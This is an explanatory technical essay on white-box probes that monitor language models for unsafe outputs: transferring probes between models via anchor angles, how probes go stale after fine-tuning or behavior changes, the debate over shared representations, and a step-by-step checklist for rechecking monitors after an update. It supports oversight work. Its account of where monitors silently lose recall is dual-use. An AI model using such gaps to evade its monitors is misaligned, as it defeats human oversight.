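Adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 24/25 and are about 16 degrees apart. Moschella and colleagues point out that many networks have normalization steps that center their activations, but RMSNorm, which many language models use, does not center them. Subtracting the average anchor activation from every vector before computing cosines would remove a shift that affects all inputs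 equally.

Their clearest demonstration used two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for the same English word had an average cosine of 0.01. When each word was instead described by its similarity to each of 300 shared anchor words, the average rose to 0.86.

### Moving probes between models

Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research applied this idea to monitoring in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They joined the activations from all layers into one vector, measured its angles to 300 or 600 anchors, and trained linear probes on those angles instead of their cosines. Since the number of angles doesn't depend on a model's size, a probe trained on one model can run on another without labels from the new one.

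For each new model, they used the probe that had worked best on the other models in the pool. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance, meaning the part above 0.5, that a probe trained on the same model would have. The results for individual datasets varied more:

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Transferred | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
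| Correct answer, MMLU (general knowledge, two choices) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, two choices) | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct, MATH | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

Most of the drop in probe performance on TruthfulQA came from Llama 3.2 3B. Probes transferred from the other models all scored near chance on it, although a probe trained on it worked well. The same happened when Bakker and Louizos moved the mathematics probes to GPT-OSS 20B, which was outside the original pool. The transferred probe scored 0.52, compared with 0.79 for one trained on GPT-OSS. Both models encoded the information, but at different angles to the anchors than the other models did.

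The losses are larger when measured as recall at a fixed false-positive rate. In one safety test, the model judged its own reply, and the probe predicted its verdict. Transfer lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890, while recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76%. A deployed monitor usually needs a false-positive rate much lower than 10%.

Bakker and Louizos also tested staleness. They trained probes to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe, then fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples with LoRA or QLoRA. The ranges below cover the average AUROC lost in the four kinds of update:

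| Model | Standard probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.065 to 0.130 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probe lost much less than the standard one, but invariance to rotation can't be the reason, because the anchors' vectors in these tests still came from the old model. If an update rotates the new activations but not the anchors, the angles between them change. The invariance holds only if the updated model processes the anchors again. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors this way, the six-layer probes did no better overall. With 512 examples on the 3B model they did worse, losing 0.058 instead of 0.033 with QLoRA and 0.065 instead of 0.036 with LoRA.

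A more likely explanation is that combining six layers makes a probe less sensitive to changes in any one of them. A standard probe that reads the same six layers would test this. For one-layer anchored probes on the 7B model, however, processing the anchors again cut the loss by 40 to 50%, so at least part of the change in that case affected anchors and test prompts alike.

### Whether models share a geometry

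The success of these transfers bears on the signaling game's premise that the code is arbitrary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as vision and language models grow, the distances they measure between examples become more alike. It proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, an update couldn't easily move "harmful" relative to "illegal" or "violent", because the distances between them would reflect the world rather than convention. The update could still rotate the entire code, since a rotation preserves every distance. A shared geometry would therefore make stale probes easier to repair, but it wouldn't prevent them from going stale.

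Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbors. Researchers take captioned pictures, find the ten pictures nearest to each one according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model, and count the overlap. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of 13.5% among 1,024 pairs but only 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbor may be the only other car, whichever model is used. In a large one, the nearest picture can show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes a car of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

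Other measures of similarity can be high by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that scores such as CKA rise with the width of the models, even for unrelated activations. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers inflates the scores further, especially in deeper models. After correcting for the scores expected from shuffled pairs, they found that agreement on nearest neighbors still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared and distances didn't converge, even between neighbors.

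In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that agreement extends beyond neighborhoods. They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the examples, and found that the trees of larger models share more links. They too found much weaker agreement on distances. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 88% of the shared links connect an example to its nearest neighbor, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighborhoods. They also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend in CKA, which leaves global convergence an open question.

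In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in the layers after it. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so models can have a high CKA without having learned the same things about the world.

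A linear probe can fail even when two models agree on which examples are closest, because a network can stretch and bend its code a good deal without changing those neighbors. The transfers by Bakker and Louizos are better evidence of a common geometry, since a probe trained on angles fails unless the angles roughly match. The results suggest that codes are only partly arbitrary. Broad categories tend to have similar relations in different models, but this is less true of finer distinctions, which safety probes often depend on. An updated model usually stays much closer to its predecessor than two separate models are to each other, because it inherits the old code rather than because every model must arrive at the same one.

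### Labels that no longer fit the model

A refit probe doesn't inherit the old probe's mistakes, but it needs labels that are still correct. If the labels record a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, developers can reuse them after any update, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did during training.

Labels that describe the model's behavior go out of date. Suppose the old model refused 500 of 1,000 test requests, and the new one refuses 400 of those 500. A probe for upcoming refusals, refitted on the old labels, would learn to flag 100 requests that the new model answers. It could score very well against those labels and still mispredict the new model's behavior. Realignment has the same problem because it reproduces the old model's scores. Developers have to collect and label the new model's responses.

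Neither remedy helps if the people who run the monitor don't know that the model has changed, which can easily happen when one company monitors a model that another hosts. If they have access to the weights, they can compare checksums. Otherwise they can save the activations for a few fixed prompts and periodically compare them with new ones. They should also save the old activations for the whole alignment set, because without them realignment is impossible once the old checkpoint is gone.

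### Checks after an update

Duan recommends testing probes again after any fine-tuning and doing cheap spot checks after quantization. The evidence so far suggests this order:

1. **Run the frozen probe on a fixed set of labelled prompts, at its deployed threshold.** The set needs many harmless prompts, since even 1,000 give only about ten false alarms at a 1% rate, and chance alone can easily change that by three. If recall and false positives are both steady, the probe still works for the kinds of harm in the set. If only the AUROC is steady, the scores have shifted or changed scale, and a new threshold should be enough.

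2. **Compare the old and new models' answers to the same prompts.** If the behavior has changed and the labels describe behavior, label the new answers and repeat the first check. The probe may have been right all along. If the behavior is the same but the probe is worse, the feature may have moved silently, or the probe may have relied on something that the model doesn't use.

3. **Realign the probe with prompts that include many harmful cases, and test it on others.** A map fitted to shuffled pairs should fail. If the real map succeeds, the information has survived, and developers can use the realigned probe once they have set its threshold. If least squares works but Procrustes alignment doesn't, added activity or a change of scale is a likelier cause than a rotation.

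4. **If realignment fails, refit the probe with current labels.** If this works, the alignment prompts probably didn't cover the feature, or the old probe depended on a cue that has since disappeared.

5. **If refitting fails too, try more examples, other layers and a nonlinear probe.** Success at another layer means that the monitor has to move there. If nothing works, the feature has probably merged with another. Developers then need a different kind of monitor, such as a classifier that reads the text, or they can reject the update.

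6. **If the behavior is unchanged and a repair worked, join the early layers of each checkpoint to the late layers of the other.** If both combinations handle harmful prompts worse than either checkpoint does, and a simple linear connector fixes them, the model's own readers have probably followed the feature to a new code. If both work as well as the original checkpoints, those readers didn't need to adapt, and the probe was reading something else.
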